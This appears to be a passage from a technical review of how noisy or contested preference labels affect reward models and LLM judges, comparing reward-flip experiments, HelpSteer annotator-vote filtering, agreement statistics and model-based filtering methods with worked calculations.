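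Part of that conflict may come from supposedly wrong labels that were right. Rahman and colleagues do not describe a second check like Zhu and Kang's. When a model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer, the reference or the checking program is sometimes at fault, so their method could even favour such cases. If 16.4% of their corrupted labels were in fact right, a nominal noise rate of 30% would really be 25%, and 70% would be 59%. This correction is too small to explain the whole difference.

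The choice of comparison probably matters more. Zhu and Kang measure how far a model falls short of one trained on clean labels, while Rahman and colleagues also ask whether it still improves on its starting point. A model that would gain about 29 points from clean labels can lose nine to noise and still gain 20. Rahman and colleagues also present their noise results as curves, on which a loss of one or two points would look close to clean. Some disagreement remains, because Zhu and Kang found measurable losses at 20% to 30% noise in a mathematics-specialised Qwen model, the kind that Rahman and colleagues found most robust.

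Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random reward errors on programming problems. With a fixed probability, they reversed the rewards for all of a problem's rollouts, much as a wrong preference label does. Training with clean rewards raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.487 to 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. Noise lowered the final score by less than 0.01 at rates up to 20% and by about 0.02 at 30%, but the score dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise because the study used only 90 test problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

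Reversing rewards one rollout at a time did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At 10% noise, the final score was 0.863 with individual reversals and 0.883 with group reversals, though the 0.863 comes from only two runs. A reversed group still separates good answers from bad ones, but in the wrong direction, whereas scattered reversals mix them together.

Rad and colleagues used scattered reversals in the experiments supporting their theory. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for two passes over about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs per setting and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems. Their measure $J$ is 1 minus the sum of the rates of the two kinds of error, so a preference dataset with 15% wrong labels has a $J$ of 0.7, which is one of the settings they tested.

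| $J$ | Bad answers rewarded | Good answers denied | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

With noisy rewards, the model kept a share of the gain from clean rewards that was close to $J$. It kept 73% at $J = 0.7$ and an average of 31% over the two settings at $J = 0.3$. When $J$ was below zero, the model lost almost all its ability, although the rewards were only slightly worse than chance.

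Plesner and colleagues' model kept about 95% of its gain at 30% noise, where $J$ is 0.4. Training time may explain much of the contrast. Noise slows learning, which reduces the gain a lot in a run of two passes but much less if training continues until scores level off. Plesner and colleagues also added no noise to a penalty for badly formatted answers, so noise did not affect the part of the gain that came from formatting.

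The studies therefore measured several different things:

| Study | Task | Kind of error | Same error on every visit? | Loss compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | mathematics | model's own wrong answers, rechecked | yes | 1.5 points at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | database queries | human mistakes | yes | 5.7 to 12.1 points at 62% |
| Rahman and colleagues | mathematics, science, graphs | model's most frequent wrong answer | yes | small up to 30% in most settings |
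| Plesner and colleagues | programming | random, whole group | no | about 2 points at 30% |
| Rad and colleagues | programming | random, each rollout | no | 2.2 points at $J = 0.7$ |

This evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a model. Of these, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train one with more than 32 billion parameters.

### What changes with two verdicts

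Qwen tolerated 70% wrong labels in mathematics, but a judge trained on preference pairs cannot. A wrong mathematics label rewards one particular wrong answer, and these answers have little in common across problems, so the correct labels can still have more influence on what the model learns. Wrong preference labels all reward choosing the worse response, which is a consistent rule that a judge could learn. If the errors are random, training favors that rule once most labels are wrong.

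Guessing also makes a judge more vulnerable to label noise at rates below 50%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that the number of options determines how often a guess earns a reward. A judge that guesses between two responses matches the label half the time, however many labels are wrong. With clean labels, sound reasoning earns a reward 50 percentage points more often than guessing does. When 20% of labels are wrong, that advantage shrinks to 30 points, a fall of 40%. In open-ended mathematics, where a guess almost never succeeds, the same noise reduces the advantage from nearly 100 points to about 80, a fall of only about 20%.

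Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole groups, which is the noise that most closely resembles wrong preference labels, but they drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. At 20% noise and five visits per problem, most of the rewards would be reversed for only 6% of the problems. With fixed preference labels, the same errors would recur on every visit, so the figure would stay at 20%. They also ran a small test on multiple-choice science questions, which are closer to a judge's task. The model scored 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% noise, but with one run per setting and 198 questions, the test could have missed a loss of several points.

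Real labelling errors also cluster on close pairs, where a judge's verdicts tend to split. Suppose 15% of labels are wrong, all of them in the 40% of pairs that are close. If groups of eight rollouts split on 90% of the close pairs and 34% of the easy ones, as in the earlier example, then 24% of the pairs that change the judge have wrong labels, compared with 15% overall.

A mistake on a close pair is less serious in one respect, because the two responses differ little in quality. It would hardly affect scores on benchmarks built around clear errors. The danger is a systematic error, such as a bias towards length. Plesner and colleagues saw how damaging such errors can be when they replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted the results. The reward kept rising while the real score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652, compared with 0.884 when training with real tests.

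### No direct test on a judge

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that trained a text-writing judge by reinforcement learning on deliberately flipped preference labels. Such an experiment would be simple to run, and it would need to compare random flips with flips on close pairs, since the two could have very different effects.

The closest test is in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which used a scalar reward model and no reinforcement learning. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with random ones. With 25% replaced, the model scored 80.4% on RewardBench and 65.5% on RM-Bench, which the paper describes as competitive with clean training. With 50% replaced, the scores fell to 75.7% and 62.9%. About half of random labels are right by chance, so these settings correspond to roughly 12% and 25% wrong labels. Random errors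 at those rates seem to harm a scalar model moderately, but a judge responds to wrong labels differently.

Noise experiments usually compare wrong labels with correct ones on the same number of examples. They therefore measure the benefit of correcting a label, not the benefit of filtering, which removes the pair and whatever the judge could have learned from it.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that removing wrong labels is enough to keep performance stable. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained a model on labels taken from its own majority vote. Performance rose, then fell rapidly as the labels grew less accurate, but masking the wrong labels prevented the decline. That experiment used the true answers to find the errors, which no filter for human preferences can do.

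Losing examples may also do little harm. For Qwen models in mathematics and science, Rahman and colleagues found that training on eight problems brought gains comparable to training on 2,048. Llama models needed at least 512 to improve meaningfully on new problems. A judge that has to learn many separate distinctions from its preference pairs may, like Llama, need more examples, in which case discarding good pairs along with the bad ones would noticeably harm its performance.

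## Dropping ties and split pairs by annotator votes

The simplest way to filter out contested pairs is to drop those on which annotators' votes split. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied a detailed rule of this kind to about 10,000 pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from largely the same team at NVIDIA, uses the rule with one change.

### The rule step by step

1. Three to five annotators judge each pair independently. They also rate each response separately, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe adding two annotators when the first three differed by more than two points on a response's helpfulness. The average was 3.41 annotators, so this probably happened for about a fifth of the pairs.
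2. Each annotator picks one of the six grades from −3 to +3 or marks both responses as invalid, for example when both give the wrong time in Singapore.
3. HelpSteer2-Preference discards the "invalid" votes and keeps the others. HelpSteer3-Preference discards the whole pair if even one annotator calls both responses invalid.
4. If more than three votes remain, the three closest to each other stay and the others go.
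5. If the highest and lowest of these three are more than two points apart, the pair goes.
6. The rounded mean of the three becomes the label. Ties (zeros) stay out of reward-model training.

The first two examples below come from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues. The third is invented.

| Votes | Three closest | Spread | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | – | out, spread above 2 |
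| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | rounds to 0, a tie |
| −2, 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 1.67 | label +2, second response better |

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the spread test removed 10% of the pairs. Of the remaining 9,125, 22% had votes that averaged to zero and were also dropped. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original set.

In every pair that reaches training, the retained votes all favour the same response. Because the scale has no zero, votes on opposite sides are at least two points apart. Three votes can therefore include both sides and still pass the spread test only if they are all −1 or +1, but then their mean rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. For a pair with exactly three votes, the procedure amounts to requiring unanimity.

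With five votes the rule is much looser, because strong dissent from two annotators does not count. In HelpSteer2, extra annotators went to the pairs whose first three ratings differed most, so the looser rule applied to some of the most contested pairs.

Ties are mostly pairs that were hard to decide between, because the retained votes all expressed slight preferences. Pairs that fail the spread test are more likely to involve an annotator's mistake or a difference in taste.

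NVIDIA describes the HelpSteer3 release as 40,476 pairs with up to three individual votes each. The fourth and fifth votes, which might have shown dissent, are missing. Apart from ties, the published votes within a pair should all favor the same response, so a developer cannot use them to apply a stricter filter.

The release includes tied pairs, which need careful handling. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a script that prepares the data for training, enters the first response of a tied pair as both the winner and the loser. The script is meant for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs without a separate reward model. In that method, the identical texts cancel out and the model learns nothing from them. But a developer who reused the output to train a judge would have it compare a text with itself and would reward it for guessing which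 copy was labeled the winner.

### Weighted kappa and why it rose

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed disagreement between two annotators with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator gives grade $i$ and the other gives grade $j$. $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen if each annotator kept the same overall grade frequencies but assigned grades without regard to the pair. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The differences between grades are squared, so if the grades are used as numbers without recoding, a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1.

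Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. Removing outlying votes and widely split pairs raised it to 0.843, and removing ties as well raised it to 0.878. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. But part of the increase follows from the procedure itself, because they removed the disagreeing votes before measuring agreement again.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose three annotators each pick one of the six grades at random, without reading the responses. Their kappa would be zero. The spread test would remove 72% of their pairs and raise kappa to 0.83 among the rest, and dropping ties as well would raise it to 0.86. Both values are within about 0.02 of the published figures.

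The real annotators were clearly not guessing, since only 10% of their pairs failed the spread test. That figure and the raw kappa of 0.489 are better measures of how far they agreed than the two higher kappas. None of these figures measures whether the agreed labels were right.

Comparisons between datasets need similar caution. Wang, Zeng and colleagues compare a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference with 0.878 for the older dataset, but the first figure includes ties and the second excludes them. The older dataset's kappa with ties included, 0.843, is the fairer comparison.

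The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.857, against 0.894 to 0.897 for the other parts, but this gap may reflect how its annotators used the scale rather than greater disagreement. They worked for a different vendor and mostly gave grades near the middle of the scale, while the others often chose −2 or +2. When grades cluster near the middle, the disagreement expected by chance is smaller, so the same actual disagreement gives a lower kappa. Judging roughly from the published standard deviations, the multilingual annotators disagreed about as much in absolute terms as those in the general part.

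### What forcing a choice does to near-equal pairs

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out the tie option to keep annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder for differences. This probably uncovers some real preferences, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

The guidelines for both datasets tell annotators to slightly prefer the shorter response if they consider the two tied. If all three annotators consider a pair tied and follow this instruction, they cast identical votes, so the pair shows perfect agreement and enters training. This tie-breaker may be sensible, and it might offset a judge's bias towards long responses. Neither paper reports how many labels came from it.

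The order of the responses may also affect annotators' preferences. Among the slight preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, 56% favoured the second response, compared with 52% of the stronger preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured what they had read last. The larger imbalance among slight preferences fits the reading-order explanation somewhat better but doesn't confirm it. Showing the judge each pair in both orders would stop it from learning to prefer a position.

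When annotators choose at random, keeping only the closest three votes makes ties harder to recognise as votes are added, although more votes should make it easier. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator picks one at random, always with a slight preference. With three votes, the rule keeps the quarter of such pairs that are unanimous. With four, it keeps 62.5%, because only a two–two split counts as a tie. With five, it keeps all of them, because at least three votes must be identical. Averaging all five votes would avoid this, because a three-to-two split of slight preferences has a mean of only 0.2.

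### Thresholds on preference strength and ratings

Other developers let annotators declare ties. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how AI companies collect preference data, describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt and were encouraged to mark responses of similar quality as tied. OpenAI then split the rankings into pairs and dropped the ties. Letting annotators mark ties records close calls directly, even with a single annotator, but a hurried annotator can also mark a tie to avoid comparing the responses carefully.

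Anthropic went further in 2022. Its crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two candidate replies and indicated how strongly they preferred one. According to the passage Chalkidis quotes, the researchers excluded ties and comparisons with the weakest available preference, then weighted the rest equally. The reasoning is that people make more mistakes when the difference between the replies is small. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues make the same argument for their own data. It is plausible, but they did not measure error rates by preference strength.

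A third of the 9,125 pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference have a final grade of −1 or +1. A threshold that drops these as well as the ties would leave about 4,100 pairs, or 40% of the original number.

A strength threshold would also change what a judge learns. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators should use "slightly better" only when the responses do not differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. The threshold would therefore remove mainly comparisons of clarity, formatting and personal preference. This might not hurt scores much on benchmarks built around clear errors, but the judge would get less training in choosing between two acceptable answers.

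A strong vote doesn't guarantee a correct label either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* classed 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work, as noisy. If the published pairs had passed Anthropic's threshold, then many contested pairs passed it too.

Users of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, can declare a tie, but the usual training format has no place for one. For example, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) trained scalar reward models on 155,577 Arena comparisons, each with one preferred and one rejected response. A developer using this format must drop declared ties or invent a winner. Dropping them is safer, but it doesn't remove votes from users who pick a winner carelessly.

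Thresholds can also apply to ratings of single responses. In HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues kept a pair only if annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by at most two points on each response, which removed about 10% of the samples. They chose two points to balance data quality against quantity, and because some disagreement reflects individual preference rather than misunderstanding. Across all stages of quality control, they and their vendor discarded about half of the annotations.

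Annotators who agree on ratings may still disagree on which response is better. If three annotators rate the first response 2, 3 and 4 and the second 4, 3 and 2, the pair passes the test, even though one annotator clearly prefers the first response, another clearly prefers the second, and the third sees no difference. A filter on direct comparisons is therefore more relevant for training a judge on preference pairs.

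### How much a majority vote helps

Suppose each annotator independently picks the worse response 25% of the time. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75 + 0.25^3 \approx 0.156$$

Taking the majority reduces wrong labels from 25% to about 16%. Requiring unanimity reduces them to 3.6% but keeps only 44% of the pairs.

Noisy labels require roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as clean ones, where $e$ is the share of wrong labels. The last column below uses this ratio to compare the options. It shows how many clean pairs would be as informative as the pairs each option keeps from an initial 100.

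| Rule | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them | Equivalent clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vote | 100% | 25.0% | 25 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 15.6% | 47 |
| All three agree | 44% | 3.6% | 38 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 10.4% | 63 |
| At least four of five agree | 65% | 2.4% | 59 |

By this measure, dropping split pairs does more harm than good. When the vote is two to one, the majority is right 75% of the time, so the filter discards three correct labels for every wrong one. Giving split pairs less weight would work better than dropping them or keeping them at full weight. With three votes per pair, it would yield the equivalent of about 52 clean pairs.

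The 25% error rate is probably too high for carefully managed annotation. If every pair in HelpSteer2-Preference had received exactly three votes and every disagreement were an error, a survival rate of 70% would imply that each vote was wrong 11% of the time. A majority of three would then be wrong on only 3.5% of pairs. The case for unanimity would be weaker still, since it would leave 69 equivalent clean pairs, compared with 86 for the majority. The true error rate could be higher than 11%, because the test was looser for pairs with extra votes.

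Filtering does better in this calculation if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose annotators err on 10% of the easy half of the pairs and 40% of the hard half, so the average is still 25%. A majority of three is then wrong on 19% of all pairs, and unanimous votes are wrong on 6.4% of the pairs they keep. Both rules yield about 38 equivalent clean pairs. But requiring unanimity removes 72% of the hard pairs and only 27% of the easy ones, which reduces the hard pairs from half of the data to 28%. Counting equivalent clean pairs treats all pairs as equally useful, but a capable judge can probably learn more from the hard ones.

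Both versions assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. If they share a blind spot, keeping only unanimous pairs can increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose a certain kind of bug is so well hidden that each annotator misses it 70% of the time and then prefers the faulty program. The majority label is wrong on 78% of all such pairs and on 93% of the unanimous ones. A vote filter removes some of these pairs, but the judge learns the same error more consistently from the rest. More votes from similar annotators would not help, though a specialist or a test that runs the code might.

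### When each pair has only one vote

When each pair has only one vote, a developer can't see which pairs would split annotators, but can estimate how noisy the labels are by having a second annotator label a random sample. If both annotators err independently at rate $q$, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 62.5% when $q$ is 25%. If they agreed on 62.5% of 500 sampled pairs, the error rate would probably be between 21% and 30%. Differences in taste also lower agreement, so part of the estimated rate may not be error.

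The sample doesn't show which of the other labels are wrong. To find out, the developer could pay for a second vote on every pair and drop the pairs where the two votes disagree. At a 25% error rate, this keeps 62.5% of the pairs and reduces the share of wrong labels among them to 10%.

It may be better to spend the annotation budget on new pairs than on repeat votes. With 3,000 votes, labeling 3,000 pairs once each gives the equivalent of 750 correctly labeled pairs. Labeling 1,500 pairs twice and dropping the disagreements gives the equivalent of 600, and taking the majority of three votes on 1,000 pairs gives about 470. Single votes are the best of these options as long as new prompts and responses cost little and errors are random. They are a poor choice for a test set, where each label needs to be right.

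A developer whose existing data has only one vote per pair has fewer options. The developer can apply a strength threshold like Anthropic's, if the annotators recorded how strong their preferences were, or remove annotators who do badly on pairs with known answers. HelpSteer2's vendor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, but this requires annotators to have labeled some of the same pairs.

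Driss and colleagues keep every pair and learn a weight for each, so that a model trained on the weighted pairs does better on a small, trusted set. On Arena votes, with science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the trusted set, this reduced a small scalar reward model's loss on unseen comparisons by 15%. The loss was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method they tested that drops pairs. Some of the gain probably came from favouring technical pairs rather than detecting bad votes, because the trusted set covered a narrower range of subjects than the training data.

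Driss and colleagues did not test judges trained with GRPO. With GRPO, a developer would have to apply a pair's weight to the advantages, because rescaling the rewards does not change the advantages.

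## Filtering by agreement among models

Many preference datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, have only one human label per pair, so developers can't use split votes to find contested pairs. Reward models can stand in for additional annotators. If several of them score the labelled loser above the labelled winner, the label may be wrong. Most tests of this idea trained scalar reward models. The few that trained judges had them imitate judgments with written-out reasoning, without reinforcement learning.

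### Ten reward models and their score margins

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, worked with the roughly 170,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF. They set aside a tenth for validation and trained ten scalar reward models on the rest. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and saw the same pairs, each in a different random order. For pair $i$, model $m$ gives the score margin

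$$d_{i,m} = r_m(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_m(x_i, y_{l,i})$$

which is positive when the model sides with the label. The mean and spread over the $M = 10$ models are

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(d_{i,m} - \hat{\mu}_i\big)^2}$$

One user asked for a singer's home address. The labelled winner refused and the loser supplied an address, and the mean margin across models was 9.16. Another user wanted help with a running routine, and both responses only asked what kind, so the mean margin was close to zero, at 0.0027. A question about studying for a test had a mean margin of −5.86 with a spread of only 0.75, which means the models consistently scored the labelled loser higher.

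About 25% of the training pairs had a mean below zero. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, which implies an error rate of about 25% by the earlier calculation for two annotators. The match between the two figures may be a coincidence.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used an experiment to set the boundaries between the types of pair. They ranked the training pairs by mean margin, cut the ranking into ten equal groups, trained a new reward model on each group and tested each model on the validation pairs.

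| Position in the ranking | Mean margin | Accuracy after training on one such group | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest 20% | below zero | worse than guessing | incorrect |
| 20% to 40% | around zero | about 50% | ambiguous |
| highest 60% | positive | well above guessing | normal |

The model trained on the top tenth of pairs was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly towards zero while its validation loss rose, which the paper attributes to superficial patterns in very easy pairs.

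Models trained on the lowest groups score below 50% partly because of how the groups were chosen. These groups contain the pairs whose labels contradict what the ten models learned from the whole dataset. A model trained only on those pairs learns the opposite preferences, so it does badly on validation pairs, which mostly follow the majority. Labels from a minority of annotators with different tastes would produce the same result, so the low accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are wrong.

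As a second check, Wang, Zheng and colleagues ranked the validation pairs in the same way, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the lowest 500. This is good evidence that pairs with very negative margins usually have bad labels. But 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, and a filter that drops everything below zero removes about eight times that share. Labels just below zero are probably closer to random. GPT-4 may also share preferences with the reward models, which would make its agreement with them weaker evidence.

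### Scoring only held-out pairs

The ten models had not been trained on the validation pairs that GPT-4 labelled. The 25% figure, however, comes from training pairs, and the models had already learned from the labels being tested.

Like a judge, a large reward model trained repeatedly on a mislabelled pair can memorise the wrong label by picking up details peculiar to that pair. The margin may then be +0.5 instead of −1.5, so the filter keeps the pair.

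The training curves in Wang, Zheng and colleagues fit this account. Accuracy rose almost equally on training and validation pairs during the first epoch, then kept rising only on the training pairs. By about 10,000 steps, or roughly two epochs, most predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They normally trained for one epoch, which limits memorisation, but any remaining memorisation would make the 25% figure too low.

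A developer can avoid the problem by scoring each pair only with models that never trained on it:

1. Split the dataset into five equal parts, keeping all pairs with the same prompt together.
2. Train a model on four parts and score the fifth.
3. Repeat this for each part, so that every pair gets a score from a model that has not seen its label.

The five models each train on 80% of the data, so the procedure takes about as much compute as four full training runs. It produces only one held-out score per pair, which can't show how much models disagree about that pair. Training ten models instead, each on a random half of the data, gives every pair about five held-out scores and takes as much compute as five full runs. These models will be somewhat weaker because each trains on fewer examples.

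Held-out scoring does not catch errors that recur throughout the dataset. If annotators often reward flattery, models trained on four of the parts will learn to do the same and will score the flattering response higher in the fifth.

### Confidence thresholds

A simpler filter keeps only pairs with a clear gap between the two responses. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested it on summaries and dialogue in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used it to label pairs of sampled responses, and then added three types of error. Random errors are equally likely for every pair. Stochastic errors become more likely as the score gap shrinks. Gaussian errors come from adding noise to each score.

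The filter converts the gap $\Delta$ between the two scores into a confidence

$$c = \sigma(|\Delta|)$$

and drops pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps everything, 0.8 requires a gap of 1.39 points, and 0.99 requires 4.60. The filter must ignore which response the label names, since a model that defines the truth would otherwise catch every wrong label.

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter removed more than half of the pairs, yet language models trained on the rest did better under stochastic and Gaussian errors at every noise rate. At 0.99, so few pairs remained that performance got worse in every setting. The filter did not help against random errors because they were as common among clear pairs as among close ones, so the noise rate stayed the same at every threshold.

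Gao and colleagues' settings allow an estimate of how much stochastic noise remains after filtering. The chance of a wrong label on a pair with gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(-|\Delta|/\gamma)$, where they tuned $\gamma$ to reach a target noise rate. With 20% wrong labels overall, a pair exactly at the 0.8 threshold is mislabeled 18% of the time for summaries and 7% for dialogue, and every other surviving pair is less likely to be mislabeled. With 40% wrong labels, these figures are 41% and 36%, so the filter probably lets through a good deal of noise.

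These results are a best case, because the confidence came from the same model that defined the right answers. A developer would have to use a model trained on the noisy labels instead. The experiments also trained language models directly on the pairs, without a reward model or a judge.

A high threshold also tends to remove the pairs most useful for training a judge with GRPO. The judge learns only from pairs on which its verdicts differ from one sample to the next, and they are more likely to differ on the close pairs that the filter drops than on the clear pairs it keeps.

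### Two models that choose each other's data

A filter that compares the model's preference with the label can catch random errors, including errors on clear pairs. But a model that filters its own training data this way can reinforce its mistakes. If it starts to favour long responses, it will have a high loss on pairs where the shorter response is labelled as better, and the filter will remove the pairs that could have corrected the bias.

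Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to prevent this with Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two scalar reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. The method drops 20% to 30% of each batch, depending on the expected noise, but both models assess the dropped pairs again in the next epoch. At the start of each epoch, the method sorts the pairs from the largest score margin to the smallest, so that both models learn from easy pairs first.

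The main experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama models and HH-RLHF, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training method | No flips (%) | 20% flipped (%) | 40% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all pairs | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model filtering by its own loss | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
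| Two models filtering for each other, no ordering | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Full method | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Exchanging data clearly beats self-filtering. With 40% of labels flipped, the full method gains 9.9 points over ordinary training and the ordering alone gains 7.1, so not all of the gain comes from removing wrong labels. On HelpSteer3, where the paper mentions no added flips, the full method raised RewardBench accuracy from 68.6% to 74.7% and RM-Bench accuracy from 56.2% to 59.3%.

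The method takes less compute than a large ensemble. Training two 3-billion-parameter models took 2.6 times the compute of training one, whereas a ten-model ensemble takes ten training runs plus another for the final model. But the two models can correct each other only where their mistakes differ. Both train on the same data and, in the main experiments, start from the same base model.

### Removing cycles of preference

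When a dataset has several responses per prompt, its labels can contradict one another. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no ranking of the three fits all the labels.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such cycles to filter training data for judges. Another model, Qwen2.5-Max, produced the labels by comparing the responses of 14 language models to each question. It judged every pair in both orders, giving 182 judgments per question. The method finds groups of responses connected by cycles, ranks the responses in each group by their wins within it, and drops every judgment that contradicts the ranking.

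This rule can remove more comparisons than necessary. In one of the paper's illustrations, B beats A and D, D beats A and C, A beats C, and C beats B. B and D have two wins each, and A and C have one each. The rule drops C's win over B, and it also drops B's win over D and A's win over C because it treats responses with equal win counts as tied. Dropping only C's win over B would have left a consistent ranking of B, D, A, C.

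Yu and colleagues filtered out about 20% of the judgments and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to imitate the rest. The share of responses in cycles fell from 64.3% with the full data to 50.5% with the filtered data. Removing a random 20% had little effect on cycles, so the reduction depended on which judgments were removed.

Average agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions out of the roughly 650 with human labels. A small gain is unsurprising, because a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always chooses the longer response never produces a cycle as long as no two responses have the same length.

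Human labels can also form a cycle when no annotator makes a mistake. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the first compares A with B, the second B with C, and the third C with A, they honestly choose A, B and C respectively, which forms a cycle. The method also cannot help with datasets that have only two responses per prompt, because a cycle needs at least three.

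### Rubrics that must lead back to the label

Other filters test whether a written explanation supports the label. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a language model the prompt, both responses and the label, and have it write a rubric that explains why the preferred response is better. A model then judges the pair with the rubric but without the label. If its verdict differs from the label, they remove the pair and its rubric from the training set. When a prompt has more than two responses, verdicts reached with the rubric must also match the labels on at least half of the comparisons between them.

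A label that fails this test is suspicious, because a model could not defend it even after seeing the answer. Passing is much weaker evidence that a label is right, because the rubric writer is instructed to find reasons why the preferred response is superior and will look for them even when the label is wrong. For example, if annotators chose a long response with a factual error, the writer can propose "gives thorough detail" as a criterion. The judging model then picks the long response, so the wrong label passes the test.

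The test can also reject correct labels. Suppose annotators rightly preferred a working program to one with a hidden bug. Even if the rubric requires correct code, a judging model that overlooks the bug can choose the faulty program. The rubric cannot point to the bug because the instructions require general principles and forbid details about the topic.

In *OpenRubrics*, the labels for science and medical questions came from reward models rather than people. Two models ranked the responses, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became the pair. On those pairs, the filter compares one set of models' judgments with another's.

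*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the rubric. A model assesses each response separately and must quote passages from the prompt and the response to support every assessment. A second step turns the differences into a short rubric, which is tested against the label in the same way. Requiring quotations makes it harder to invent a flaw, but the model can still easily quote evidence that one response is more detailed.

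Both methods produced strong judges, but it is unclear how much the filter contributed. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on *OpenRubrics* averaged 70.1% across its benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the same base model prompted to write and apply rubrics. That difference combines the effects of fine-tuning, better rubrics and filtering. In *CDRRM*, the average rose from 76.4% without rubrics to 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 85.8% with the full method. This comparison does not isolate the filter's effect either.

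### Wrong labels, hard pairs and shared biases

A negative margin can mean that the label is wrong, that the pair is hard and the models missed what the annotator saw, or that the models share a bias. The margin alone cannot distinguish these cases. Neither can the spread, because ten models that overlook the same bug will agree closely with one another.

A short calculation shows when such a filter removes mostly wrong labels. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels, and let the ensemble pick the better response with probability $a$, whether or not the label is right. The filter drops every pair on which the ensemble and the label differ. It therefore drops a share $e\,a$ of all pairs with wrong labels and a share $(1-e)(1-a)$ with right ones. The first is larger only if

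$$a > 1 - e$$

Most of the dropped labels are wrong, in other words, only if the ensemble is right more often than the human labels are. With 20% wrong labels, the results are as follows:

| Accuracy of the ensemble | Pairs dropped | Dropped pairs with right labels | Wrong labels among the kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 5.9% |
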